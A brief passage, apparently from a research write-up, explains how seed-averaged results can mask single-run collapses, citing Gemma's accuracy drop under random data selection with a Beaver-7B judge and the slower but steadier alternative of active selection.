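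Averages over seeds can also hide failures. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points over three runs that used random selection and Beaver-7B as judge, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Those figures are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. Active selection avoided such collapses in the same setting, but each training cycle took 20 times as long.
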